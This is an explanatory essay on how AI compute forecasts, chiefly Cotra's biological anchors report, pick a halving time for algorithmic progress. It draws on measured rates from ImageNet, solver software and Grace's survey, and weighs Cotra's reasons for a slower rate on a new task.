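# Choosing a rate of algorithmic progress for AI compute forecasts: why a new task may be given a slower rate than a well-studied one

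## What a compute forecast is, and what a halving time measures

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a leading forecast of advanced AI, tried to estimate when somebody could afford to train an AI system with effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Ajeya Cotra was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on the risks of AI. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for training every two to three years. That was slower than the 16-month halving time that two researchers at the AI company OpenAI had just measured in image recognition, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). The difference between the two rates compounds. Over twenty years, a 16-month halving time cuts the computation required about 33,000-fold, while a halving time of 30 months, the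 middle of Cotra's range, cuts it 256-fold.

### Two quantities and the year they meet

A compute forecast assumes that the supply of computation limits AI development. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train a given system, and how much the best-funded developer could buy in each future year. The amount required falls as researchers find better algorithms, while the amount the developer can buy rises as spending grows and chips get cheaper. The forecast date is the year in which the developer can first buy the amount required.

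Both sides are measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip can perform each second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the NVIDIA A100, a processor for AI work with a rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The language model GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the forecast. That is roughly what 530 A100s could perform in a week at full speed. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten, or about 3.32 doublings.

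In 2020 the required and the affordable amounts were very far apart. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of the report for lay readers, put the cost of training a model larger than a human brain on the hardest human tasks at around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, set out in a 2022 guide the three trends that close the gap in Cotra's model:

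- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- Better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a ceiling.

In symbols, let R be the compute that the system would need with 2020 methods, T the halving time in months, and A(t) the compute that a developer can afford t months after 2020. Training becomes affordable once

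A(t) ≥ R × 2^(−t/T)

Nobody knows R even to within a few orders of magnitude, so Cotra gave it a probability distribution, called the requirements distribution. The forecast is therefore a probability for each year. Karnofsky rounds the results to a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

### What R refers to

Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on the world, leaving open how it would work. In an interview with Filan (2021), she gave a working definition of software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of about every 25. A transformative model is a single trained model that would have this effect once many copies of it were at work. She used the year in which such a model becomes affordable as a stand-in for the year in which transformative AI arrives. She told Filan that transformative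 AI could arrive earlier, because several specialised models might together have the same effect, or later, because suitable training data and environments might not yet exist when the model becomes affordable.

To estimate R, Cotra took the human brain as proof that some finite amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. She then framed six hypotheses, called anchors, about how much a machine would need. The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 operations that a brain performs between birth and age 32 (10^15 a second for 10^9 seconds). She raised that figure by several orders of magnitude, partly because machine learning needs far more examples than a person does. The evolution anchor counts the operations in animal nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10^25 a second over 10^16 seconds. Three neural network anchors assume a model that runs on about ten times the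 computation of a brain, and extrapolate its data needs from those of existing networks. They differ in the horizon, which is how long a model acts before it gets feedback on whether it did well. The genome anchor assumes a long horizon, but gives the model only about as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
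| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (minutes to weeks) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (up to years) | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that the requirement exceeds anything the anchors imply, in which case Cotra assumed no transformative AI this century. The weights are her own judgement. She told Filan that they were the most subjective part of the exercise and that most of the criticism she had received was about them. The most heavily weighted anchor is more than eleven orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute.

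These figures hold for the architectures and algorithms of 2020. Cotra stressed that distributions for later years should put more probability on small amounts of compute, because algorithms improve. The halving time sets how fast that shift happens.

### Measuring a halving time

Most AI research presents progress as a higher score on some test, without counting the compute used. Hernandez and Brown held the score fixed and tracked the training compute needed to reach it. Computer scientists do much the same when they compare sorting methods by the number of steps each one takes to sort a list.

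To measure progress at fixed performance, researchers choose a level of performance that some model has already reached and count the FLOP used to train that model. They then train each later design only until it reaches the same level, and count again. The lowest count so far, tracked over time, shows how the required compute falls. For their main result, Hernandez and Brown chose AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification. AlexNet is the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks.

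Counting FLOP excludes savings that don't come from algorithms. Hernandez and Brown cite a contest in which entrants cut the dollar cost of reaching one ImageNet accuracy level from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. By their own count, the FLOP needed to reach the same accuracy had fallen only tenfold. Cheaper cloud services, better chips and fuller use of those chips also lower the dollar cost. A compute forecast already includes these savings in its estimate of how much compute developers can afford, so a forecaster who derived T from dollar costs would count them twice.

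The halving time is the number of months elapsed divided by the number of halvings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the total reduction. Suppose that a task took 1,000 units of compute at first and 250 units four years later. The requirement has halved twice in 48 months, so T is 24 months. Some sources call the same number the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency. Others quote a yearly factor, and the conversion is

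yearly factor = 2^(12/T)

| Halving time (months) | Yearly gain in efficiency | Years for a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1.26× | 10.0 |
| 24 | 1.41× | 6.6 |
| 16 | 1.68× | 4.4 |
| 12 | 2.00× | 3.3 |
| 8 | 2.83× | 2.2 |

The rows for 36 and 24 months bracket Cotra's assumption, and the 16-month row is the ImageNet result. The eight-month row is the estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also converts that estimate to 2.83× a year. The halving time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly factor, so a threefold gain each year means a halving time of 7.6 months.

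Changing a halving time by a few months can have a trivial or a very large effect on the rate of progress, depending on how long the halving time was to begin with. Shortening it from 24 months to 16 raises the yearly factor from 1.41 to 1.68, and shortening it by another eight months raises the factor to 2.83.

Algorithmic gains can also go on the other side of the inequality. Multiplying both sides by 2^(t/T) gives A(t) × 2^(t/T) ≥ R. The left-hand side is now effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. The crossing date is the same, but R is now fixed and only effective compute rises. OpenAI, in its announcement of the ImageNet result, compared this to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a given amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012. Hernandez and Brown roughly estimated that effective compute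 for the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, by multiplying a 300,000-fold increase in physical compute by a 25-fold efficiency gain on their image task. They called this calculation more speculative than the rest of their paper, because it applies a rate from one image task to game-playing and language systems.

A weakness of effective compute is that it reduces every kind of algorithmic improvement to a single multiplier. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, still uses it, with the caveat that algorithmic progress may be greater at some scales of training than at others. Heim and Koessler regard effective compute as a better guide to a model's risks than raw training compute, but much harder to measure.

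### Why the rate for an untried task has to be inferred

A fixed-performance measurement needs a first model to set the performance level and the starting FLOP count. Hernandez and Brown could measure only from AlexNet onward, so their figure excludes whatever compute AlexNet itself saved over earlier designs. They think that saving was large. To illustrate how large such savings can be, they consider DQN, a game-playing system from 2013. Simply enlarging it until it played Go as well as AlphaGo, a later and more specialised program, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. Nobody ran that experiment, so no measured trend includes the saving.

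Scaling laws, which are curves relating a model's performance to its training compute, partly solve this problem. A researcher can extend an old method's curve to the performance of a new model and estimate how much compute the old method would have needed to match it. This estimate is an extrapolation, and it still requires knowing the new model's performance. In 2020, nobody could say where on the curve a transformative model's performance would fall.

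In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, Cotra argued that because no one had trained a transformative model, any fall in the compute needed to train one would have to come through progress on proxy tasks. An architectural idea that reduces the compute needed to train image classifiers or language models might also reduce it for a transformative model, even if no one intended that. So the forecaster has to decide which measured tasks are fair proxies, and then whether to use their halving time unchanged, lengthen it or shorten it.

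The direction of that adjustment is not obvious, because measured halving times describe catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to reproduce a capability that some model has already shown. A forecast of the first transformative model concerns frontier progress, which is improvement in methods that makes possible a capability no model has yet shown. OpenAI compares the two kinds of progress to the chip industry's "tick-tock" rhythm, because a new AI capability takes a lot of compute at first and refined versions then take much less.

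*GATE* allows that catch-up progress may be faster than progress toward a capability no model has yet reached, which would justify a longer halving time in a forecast like Cotra's. Hernandez and Brown leaned toward the opposite view. They reasoned that better methods may take a task from infeasible to feasible with a lot of compute before a capability first appears, and that gains in that period may often come faster than later ones. But they also acknowledged that the techniques behind the ImageNet gains might reduce compute only slightly on tasks that had received less investment and shown less progress, such as certain kinds of reasoning. We can't use the 16-month figure to choose between these views, because it comes from a single heavily studied task and its data begin with the model that first reached the target.

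## 2013 to May 2020: first measurements, all on well-studied problems

Seven years before the ImageNet result, Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) gathered the records she could find of algorithms getting faster. Grace was a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. She wanted to know how fast an AI might improve once intelligence had become a software problem, and the history of ordinary algorithms was the closest evidence available.

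### Six domains and a warning about selection

Her domains were Boolean satisfiability (SAT, a kind of logic puzzle), game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research (the mathematics of planning and scheduling) and machine learning. Where the records were good enough, she took overall progress and subtracted the part that faster hardware would have produced. Chess programs, for example, had gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale over four decades. Hardware seemed to explain about half of that, judging by how many points a program gains when it runs on a faster computer, but the estimates were noisy.

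Grace concluded that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware in many of these areas. If hardware performance doubles every two years, that corresponds to a halving time of two to four years, which overlaps with the range Cotra later chose. But the individual rates varied widely. Some solvers for mixed-integer programming, a type of planning problem, had doubled in speed every year. SAT solvers took roughly 10% less time each year, which is a halving time of more than six years. For machine learning she had mostly accuracy scores, and these showed steeply diminishing gains. AI Impacts, a research group, cautions in its online summary of her report that the figures stop in 2013 and that machine learning had seen more progress by 2017.

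Grace advised treating many of her estimates as "optimistic rather than representative". People write about the problems where progress is fastest, and some of them have a research programme to promote. Good measures also attract effort, so qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than the vaguer ones people care about. She trusted competitions more, because their organisers choose the problems before anyone knows the results.

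On 189 industrial and handcrafted SAT problems that came up in consecutive contests between 2007 and 2011, the best solving time fell by 19% a year. Grace also looked at a set of SAT problems that the computer scientist João Marques-Silva had picked to illustrate fast progress. The solving time for one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, a factor of about 16,000. She couldn't identify the hardware used.

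Her contest data also hint that solvers improve faster on difficult problems. Performance improved by 9% a year on problems that first took under a second, and by 24% on those that first took more than 100 seconds. This is weak support for expecting rapid progress on a hard new task, because a problem that happened to run slowly in one contest will tend to look improved in the next, and the comparison leaves out problems that nobody solved. Every solver Marques-Silva tested, including one from 2008, failed on one of his problems, c6288.

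*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021), a much broader survey, later supported the warning about selection. It used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each family solving one problem. About half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year. For problems with a million data points, the median family improved by 15% a year, a halving time of about five years. With a billion data points, the median was 28%, a halving time of just under three years. Sherry and Thompson considered only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, so their median isn't an estimate for neural networks, but their results make it hard to treat a rate from one or two famous problems as typical. They note that some of the stagnant families may have received little attention, while others may have already reached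 the mathematical optimum.

### Mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer programming is the fastest long-run series in Grace's report and also the easiest to check. It means finding the best plan under constraints when some quantities, such as the number of ships to send, must be whole numbers. Companies pay for software that does this, so researchers can run dated releases of the same product side by side.

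*A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) describes such a test. In late 2007, Bixby ran 1,892 real-world problems on twelve releases of CPLEX, a commercial solver, using identical machines and a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. For each pair of consecutive releases, he computed the geometric mean of the ratios between their solving times, then multiplied these means to get a total speedup of more than 29,000. He then measured a further speedup of 16.2 across releases of Gurobi, a newer solver whose first version in 2009 roughly matched the last CPLEX release in his test. Multiplying the two gives a speedup of about 470,000, or nearly 19 doublings. Hernandez and Brown plotted the series and found a doubling every 13 months over 21 years. Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip performance, gave a gain of about 1,500-fold over the same period.

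They attached several caveats. As chief executive of Gurobi, Bixby had an incentive to show large gains. He also recorded 30,000 seconds for any solver that ran out of time, which makes the older solvers look faster than they were and the total speedup look smaller. Hernandez and Brown knew of no related field where more algorithmic progress had been measured over the period. Grace pointed out that mixed-integer programming had come to people's attention because of its performance gains.

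Hernandez and Brown call the trend surprisingly consistent, but Bixby's account shows less even progress across individual releases. The largest jump, more than tenfold, came in 1998. By then researchers had published some thirty years of relevant theory, but commercial solvers used almost none of it until CPLEX's developers set out to implement as much of it as they could. In this case the measured rate depended on when somebody paid to implement existing ideas.

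Bixby's figures for plain linear programming, in which no quantity has to be a whole number, show why extrapolation is risky. Algorithms became about 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004, which works out to a halving time of roughly 16 months, the same as ImageNet's. But in 2012 Bixby reported essentially no gains in the standard algorithms since 2004. Extrapolation had also failed in the other direction in the mid-1980s, when practitioners generally believed that linear programming had matured, just before its fastest period of progress.

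Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) later found much lower rates for both kinds of problem. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, they compared solvers from the start and end of that period and found average algorithmic speedups of about 50 times for mixed-integer problems and nine times for linear ones, which imply halving times of about 40 months and six years. They think these averages considerably underestimate algorithmic progress, so the true rate for mixed-integer problems is probably higher. Even so, a forecaster who had used the 13-month series to predict the following decade would have had little margin for error.

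### The ImageNet measurement in detail

Hernandez and Brown set their target at 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, meaning that the correct label is among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of test images. That was the accuracy of the AlexNet re-implementation they used. The original AlexNet paper reported 83.0%, but the papers they compared didn't all test their networks in the same way. For most later designs they trained publicly available re-implementations, largely with the suggested settings. They calculated compute as

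training FLOP = FLOP per image × images per epoch × epochs

An epoch is one pass through the training set of 1.28 million images. AlexNet used 0.77 billion FLOP per image and trained for 90 epochs. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, used 0.39 billion FLOP per image and, according to its developers, reached the target in four epochs. The number of images per epoch is the same for both, so the ratio of their training compute is (0.77 × 90) / (0.39 × 4), or about 44. The compute needed to reach the target therefore halved roughly five and a half times between 2012 and 2019.

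Only five later designs set a new efficiency record. The table splits each one's gain over AlexNet into two factors that multiply to the total, except for rounding.

| Network | Total gain | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from fewer FLOP per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 4.3× | 11× | 0.38× |
| MobileNet v1 | 11× | 8.2× | 1.35× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21× | 3.8× | 5.5× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25× | 4.5× | 5.5× |
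| EfficientNet-b0 | 44× | 22× | 2.0× |

GoogLeNet used more than twice as much compute per epoch as AlexNet but needed an eleventh as many epochs. The ShuffleNets mainly reduced the compute used in each epoch. In EfficientNet, faster learning accounts for about four and a half of the five and a half halvings in compute. Many well-known networks of the period don't appear in the table because they never held the record. VGG-11, for example, was eventually more accurate than AlexNet but needed about 40% more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

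Because so much of the gain comes from the number of epochs, the result depends on how long AlexNet's developers trained it. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold gain, and a halving time of about 18 months.

The learning rate, which controls how far a network adjusts itself at each training step, had a larger effect. Under the standard schedule, the learning rate drops tenfold after 30 epochs, and many networks jumped to AlexNet's accuracy in the next epoch. Hernandez and Brown replaced this drop with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. The change often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing final accuracy. If the overall 44-fold gain were two to four times smaller, the halving time would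 be about 20 to 25 months, and the slower end would fall inside Cotra's range. This is only an illustration, because the EfficientNet figure came from its developers' own training run.

Other errors instead understate progress. Developers tune their networks for final accuracy, so the later designs could probably have reached AlexNet's accuracy with less compute if developers had tuned them for that. The AlexNet re-implementation also started training from better initial values than the original, which made the baseline look more efficient. I therefore treat "16 months" as a central estimate that could be off by several months in either direction.

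### Other accuracy levels and other tasks

To check whether the result depended on the target, Hernandez and Brown repeated the measurement at the accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network that scores 92.9%. They found a halving time of 17 months. (The published inputs, a tenfold fall in four years, would give 14 or 15 months, so at least one of them is loosely rounded.) They also made rough estimates for translation, Go and the video game Dota 2, and found much faster progress there.

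| Task | Systems compared | Fall in compute | Period | Implied halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq to Transformer | 61× | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation | GNMT to Transformer | 9× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero | 8× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five to its rerun | 5× | 3 months | 1.3 months |

Each row compares two systems. For the 61-fold figure, Hernandez and Brown used an estimate of 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP for Seq2Seq, a translation network from 2014. The Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP in total and matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through training. For Go, they estimated that AlphaZero used 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero overall and matched it after 390,000 of 700,000 training steps. Together, these give an eightfold reduction in the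 compute needed to match AlphaGo Zero.

The Dota 2 figure is the least reliable. OpenAI's announcement gives the interval as three months, while the paper gives two months and a halving time of 25 days. The original system also trained for ten months while the game's publisher changed the rules roughly every two weeks. The rerun trained from scratch on the final version, so part of the fivefold reduction in compute came from learning a stable game.

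Short windows like these can mislead because algorithmic progress is uneven. A window that starts with a first, unrefined system and ends with a breakthrough includes the gain but leaves out the slow years around it. If the compute needed for Go had stayed flat for four years after AlphaZero, the same eightfold saving would have given a halving time of 20 months, longer than ImageNet's. ImageNet's own halving time was about 11 months between AlexNet in 2012 and GoogLeNet in 2014, but about four years between the first ShuffleNet in 2017 and the second in 2018.

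Hernandez and Brown had a similar reservation about Go and Dota 2, where the gains came mostly from one research group over a short time. They didn't think those rates belonged with the ones for vision and translation. The three-year translation result is harder to dismiss and is the best evidence in the paper that 16 months was too slow for some tasks.

### How far the authors would generalise

All the tasks that Hernandez and Brown measured had received a lot of researcher time or compute, and people in the field agreed that capabilities on them had improved greatly. Hernandez and Brown expected similar rates on other tasks that met both conditions. Like Grace, they recognised that this is a selected group, since investment may go to problems where progress is already happening. They also thought that rising investment had probably helped to sustain the rate. Private investment in AI start-ups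 grew from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018.

Hernandez and Brown credited most of the 44-fold gain to a few techniques, such as sparser connections between layers, keeping the signals inside a network at a steady scale, and letting signals skip layers. They considered these techniques relatively independent of the task, which is the case for applying the same rate to a new one. Some of the gain also came from choosing the right size of network. When they shrank ResNet-50 to suit AlexNet's accuracy, it reached that accuracy with 2.1 times less compute. Developers can do this only when they know roughly how large a network the target requires, and nobody knew that for a transformative model.

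Hernandez and Brown argued from an extreme case that progress is faster before a capability appears. Many problems could at first be solved only by brute-force search, which can need an astronomical amount of computation. Whatever made these problems feasible must have saved far more computation than any later refinement. Sherry and Thompson found leaps of this kind, from exponentially growing computation to a manageable amount, but only in a minority of algorithm families. For recent AI systems, Hernandez and Brown suggested that new capabilities might represent a gain of 100-fold or more.

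The rate of progress depends on how long a saving took as well as on its size. A 1,000-fold reduction over ten years is a halving time of 12 months, but over thirty years it is 36 months. Hernandez and Brown put no dates on the gains that preceded AlexNet, and they claimed only that their limiting case lends "some support" to a faster rate before a capability appears. Researchers had been working on image recognition for decades by 2012, so the savings before AlexNet could have been very large but accumulated more slowly than those that followed.

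## July 2020: the argument for a halving time of two to three years

Cotra had written most of her report by July 2020, two months after Hernandez and Brown published the ImageNet measurement. She released it on 18 September with a post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). In the post, she warned that many of the numbers weren't settled. Her argument for a halving time of two to three years takes up about two pages of the report's fourth part. She starts from published rates of algorithmic progress, gives three reasons why a transformative model might improve more slowly, and then uses her judgement to lengthen the halving times.

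### The published rates she started from

Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown, from whom she took halving times of 16 months for ImageNet and 13 months for mixed-integer programming. The only other systematic attempt to measure algorithmic progress she knew of was Grace's, which she chose not to examine in detail. Grace had gathered her data largely before deep learning took off, and her results are hard to convert into a reduction in the computation needed for a fixed task. Cotra relied instead on Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who knew Grace's results. She reports, in the passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, that he thought they were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

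Christiano's range leaves out the slowest of Grace's domains, SAT solvers, which took more than six years to halve their running time. Cotra's starting points also leave out the fastest results in Hernandez and Brown's paper, including the six-month halving time for translation, the measured task closest to what language models do. Including translation would have given a range of 6 to 36 months, with a geometric mean of just under 15 months. Cotra may also have counted the same evidence twice in the 13-month figures, because mixed-integer programming is the fastest long-run series in both works.

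Cotra gave no formula for deriving two to three years from these figures. Hadshar tried to infer one in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's inputs with the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament. Hadshar guessed that Cotra's unadjusted range began at 14 months, which would make the adjustment a factor of about 1.7 (24 ÷ 14). Dividing 36 months by the same factor puts the upper end of the unadjusted range at 21 months. That is far below Christiano's 36 months, so on this reading Cotra gave most of the weight to Hernandez and Brown. Her final range is 1.5 times the ImageNet halving time at the fast end and 2.25 times at the slow end.

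A forecaster who trusted Grace's records as much as the ImageNet result would need less adjustment, or none, because the range of 24 to 36 months lies entirely within the range Christiano drew from Grace.

### Benchmarks that researchers can optimise directly

Cotra suspected that the published rates were too fast for a transformative task because they came from narrow problems that had simple, clear benchmarks and that large groups of researchers could work on directly. Researchers can quickly test whether a new image classifier beats the old one, but they have no comparable test for the ability to transform an economy.

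One way to formalise this is to treat the ImageNet rate as an unusually fast draw from a wide spread of rates. The best guess for a new task then lies between ImageNet's rate and a typical one. ImageNet's compute requirement halved 0.75 times a year. The median algorithm family in Sherry and Thompson's survey, which came out a year after Cotra's report, improved by 15% a year on problems with a million data points, or about 0.2 halvings a year. A forecaster who gives ImageNet 54% of the weight and the median family the rest gets a halving time of 24 months. Giving ImageNet only 24% gets 36 months. But the median family is a poor guide to progress on problems that companies invest in heavily, so the 24% weight is hard to defend for advanced AI.

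It is also unclear how directly anyone was optimising what Hernandez and Brown measured, the compute needed to match AlexNet. Developers of image classifiers mostly tuned them for final accuracy, and that compute fell as a by-product. Hadshar collects similar doubts from the tournament's forecasters, who had to predict future efficiency on ImageNet. One team noticed that OpenAI had invited researchers to submit more efficient models to a public leaderboard, and that nobody appeared to have done so. Others pointed out that users may care more about accuracy, and that attention had moved to very large models. These observations come from after 2020, so they don't show what motivated researchers between 2012 and 2019. Still, if the 16-month rate was partly a by-product, Cotra's comparison between direct and indirect progress is less clear-cut than it first appears.

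The point about benchmarks was strongest in 2020, when few people were training very large models, and should weaken as spending rises. In her own spending forecast, Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that a developer would pay about $100 billion for one by 2040. Halving the compute for a $1 billion run saves $500 million, a much stronger incentive to reduce training costs than any ImageNet researcher had. One tournament team similarly argued that efficiency would matter more as models grew and available compute became the limit. Cotra nevertheless used the same halving times for the whole period to 2100, subject to ceilings on the total saving.

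### Gains that arrive through proxies

Cotra's second reason was that a model nobody has trained can get cheaper only through work on proxy tasks.

Let s be the share of a proxy's halvings that carry over to the transformative model. If the compute needed for the proxy halves every T months, the compute needed for the transformative model halves every T/s months. With ImageNet as the proxy, T is 16. A halving time of 24 months then requires s = 2/3, and one of 36 months requires s = 4/9.

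Because s counts halvings, a moderate reduction in s makes the total reduction in compute much smaller. ImageNet's 44-fold gain shrinks to about 12-fold if two-thirds of the halvings carry over, and to about fivefold if four-ninths do. If incomplete carry-over were Cotra's only reason for the adjustment, her range would amount to a claim that seven years of work on image recognition cut the compute needed to train a transformative model by a factor of 5 to 12.

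Nobody has measured s for a transformative model, but the techniques behind the ImageNet gains give some idea of it. Hernandez and Brown thought most of them were fairly independent of the task, and the Transformer also uses skip connections and a method of keeping signals at a steady scale. Choosing the right network size carries over less well, and it reduced compute by a factor of 2.1 in their test with ResNet-50. If the 44-fold total includes a gain of this size, and everything except that gain carries over, then s is about 0.8 and the halving time is 20 months. The halving time would reach 24 months or more only if more of the gains failed to carry over.

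A transformative model could also benefit from progress in several fields at once. Suppose a third of ImageNet's 0.75 halvings a year and a third of translation's 2 halvings a year carry over to it. Together they come to about 0.92 halvings a year, or a halving time of 13 months, which is shorter than ImageNet's. The rates can be added only if the two fields contribute different techniques. If both gained from skip connections, adding their rates counts the same saving twice.

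How much is lost also depends on how much the transformative model differs from its proxies. Cotra told Filan that she was imagining a model "like GPT-3 or something like that". If the first transformative model is a larger language model, work on language models is almost direct work on the target, and s for that proxy should be close to 1. It could exceed 1 if some techniques save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. The proxy argument is a good reason to distrust ImageNet as a guide, but it supports a slower rate only if efficiency on closer proxies isn't improving much faster than it did on ImageNet.

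### Several problems at once

Cotra also thought that halving the compute needed for a transformative model might require progress on several partly independent problems, such as vision, language and motor control.

Suppose that training has three parts, each of which uses a third of the compute at the start. The compute needed for one part halves every 16 months, for another every 24 months, and for the last every 48 months. The table sets the total compute at the start to 100.

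| Part of the cost | Start | After 8 years | After 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 16 months | 33.3 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Halves every 24 months | 33.3 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Halves every 48 months | 33.3 | 8.3 | 2.1 |
| Total | 100 | 10.9 | 2.2 |

The total falls about ninefold in the first eight years, for an average halving time of about 30 months, the middle of Cotra's range. By then the slowest part makes up 76% of what remains. Over the next eight years the total falls only about fivefold, and the average halving time lengthens to about 42 months.

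The number of parts does not by itself change the halving time. If the compute needed for each of the three parts halves every 16 months, so does the total. Having several parts slows progress only when some of them improve more slowly than others, or when researchers have to divide limited effort among them.

Rates differed greatly between the tasks studied by Grace and by Hernandez and Brown, so unequal progress is plausible. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, an online discussion of Cotra's report, describes one case. A developer repeating evolution on a computer would have to pay for simulated environments as well as the learning algorithm, and the two costs could fall at different rates. The example in the table probably overstates the slowdown, though, because it holds each rate fixed for 16 years. Once one part makes up three-quarters of the total cost, developers have a strong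 reason to move their best researchers onto it.

The spreading of effort across fields is a weaker reason to expect slow progress. If a research community of fixed size had to cover three fields instead of one, and if halvings per year in each field grew with the square root of the effort spent on it, a 16-month halving time would lengthen to about 28 months. But vision, language and robotics already had separate research communities in 2020, and the 16-month rate came from the work on vision. Private funding was also growing fast, so investment wasn't fixed.

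None of Cotra's three reasons has to be very strong to produce her range. If they contribute equally and their effects multiply, each has to lengthen the halving time by about 14% to reach the low end (a factor of 1.5 in total) and about 31% to reach the high end (a factor of 2.25). But the points about benchmarks and proxies overlap. Both depend on nobody having been able to work on the target directly, so a forecaster who applies both in full adjusts for the same thing twice.

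### A rate and a ceiling for each anchor

Cotra set a separate halving time for each of her six anchors. She also gave each anchor a ceiling, the largest total reduction in required compute that she allowed algorithms to achieve.

| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time | Ceiling (orders of magnitude) | Median by 2100 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 2 | 10^26 |
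| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 3 years | 2 | 3 × 10^29 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 3 | 3 × 10^30 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 3 | 3 × 10^31 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 2 years | 4 | 10^34 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 5 | 10^36 |

All the figures are approximate, which is why the short-horizon row doesn't quite add up. Her assumption is usually summarized as two to three years, including by Epoch AI. This leaves out the 3.5 years for the lifetime anchor, which has only 5% of the weight. The anchors with a two-year halving time have 55%, so the fast end of the range represents her forecast better than the slow end.

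Cotra explains the differences, in a passage Hadshar quotes, by arguing that if an anchor's compute requirement is low, further savings should be hard to find and less room for them should remain. If the lifetime anchor is correct, a developer could train a transformative model using 2020 methods with about 10^28 FLOP, only 10,000 times what a human brain performs while growing up. Researchers would then already have found most of the large savings. If the evolution anchor is correct, 2020 methods are hardly better than a blind search through possible brains, and much room for improvement remains.

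The ceilings look conservative compared with the brain. Each covers about 30% of the distance, in orders of magnitude, between the 2020 median and the brain's 10^24 operations, except the lifetime anchor's, which covers half. But a newborn's brain already has a structure that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce, and AI developers may have no easy way to copy it.

Cotra's comparison of machine learning with evolution, which she described to Filan, gives another rough check. She observed that human designs tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. For instance, cameras are bulkier and take more resources to make than eyes for the detail they capture, although solar panels convert sunlight better than leaves do. She guessed that machine learning was a couple of orders of magnitude behind evolution in this sense. Catching up would cut the compute needed to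 run a model by a factor of about 100, and the compute needed to train it by the same factor if the number of training steps stayed the same. That improvement alone would account for the entire reduction in compute she allowed for the short-horizon anchor.

Pairing low requirements with slow progress is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of her argument. If tasks with more room for improvement progress faster, a task that no model can yet perform should improve faster than image recognition, unless something else slows it. Later researchers were able to test this objection.

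### Steady progress and breakthroughs

The halving times cover only what Cotra called incremental progress, in which researchers keep improving architectures and learning algorithms. She separately considered breakthroughs, which she defined as discoveries that make it broadly feasible to train a transformative model when this was previously impossible or astronomically difficult.

The two need separate treatment because halving an infinite requirement leaves it infinite. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a summary of a later model that builds on Cotra's, explains that Cotra's model combines steady algorithmic progress with a requirements distribution that allows that no amount of compute might be enough with today's ideas. A breakthrough could make such a task possible with a finite amount of compute. The ImageNet series begins after the first success, so it can't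 help estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

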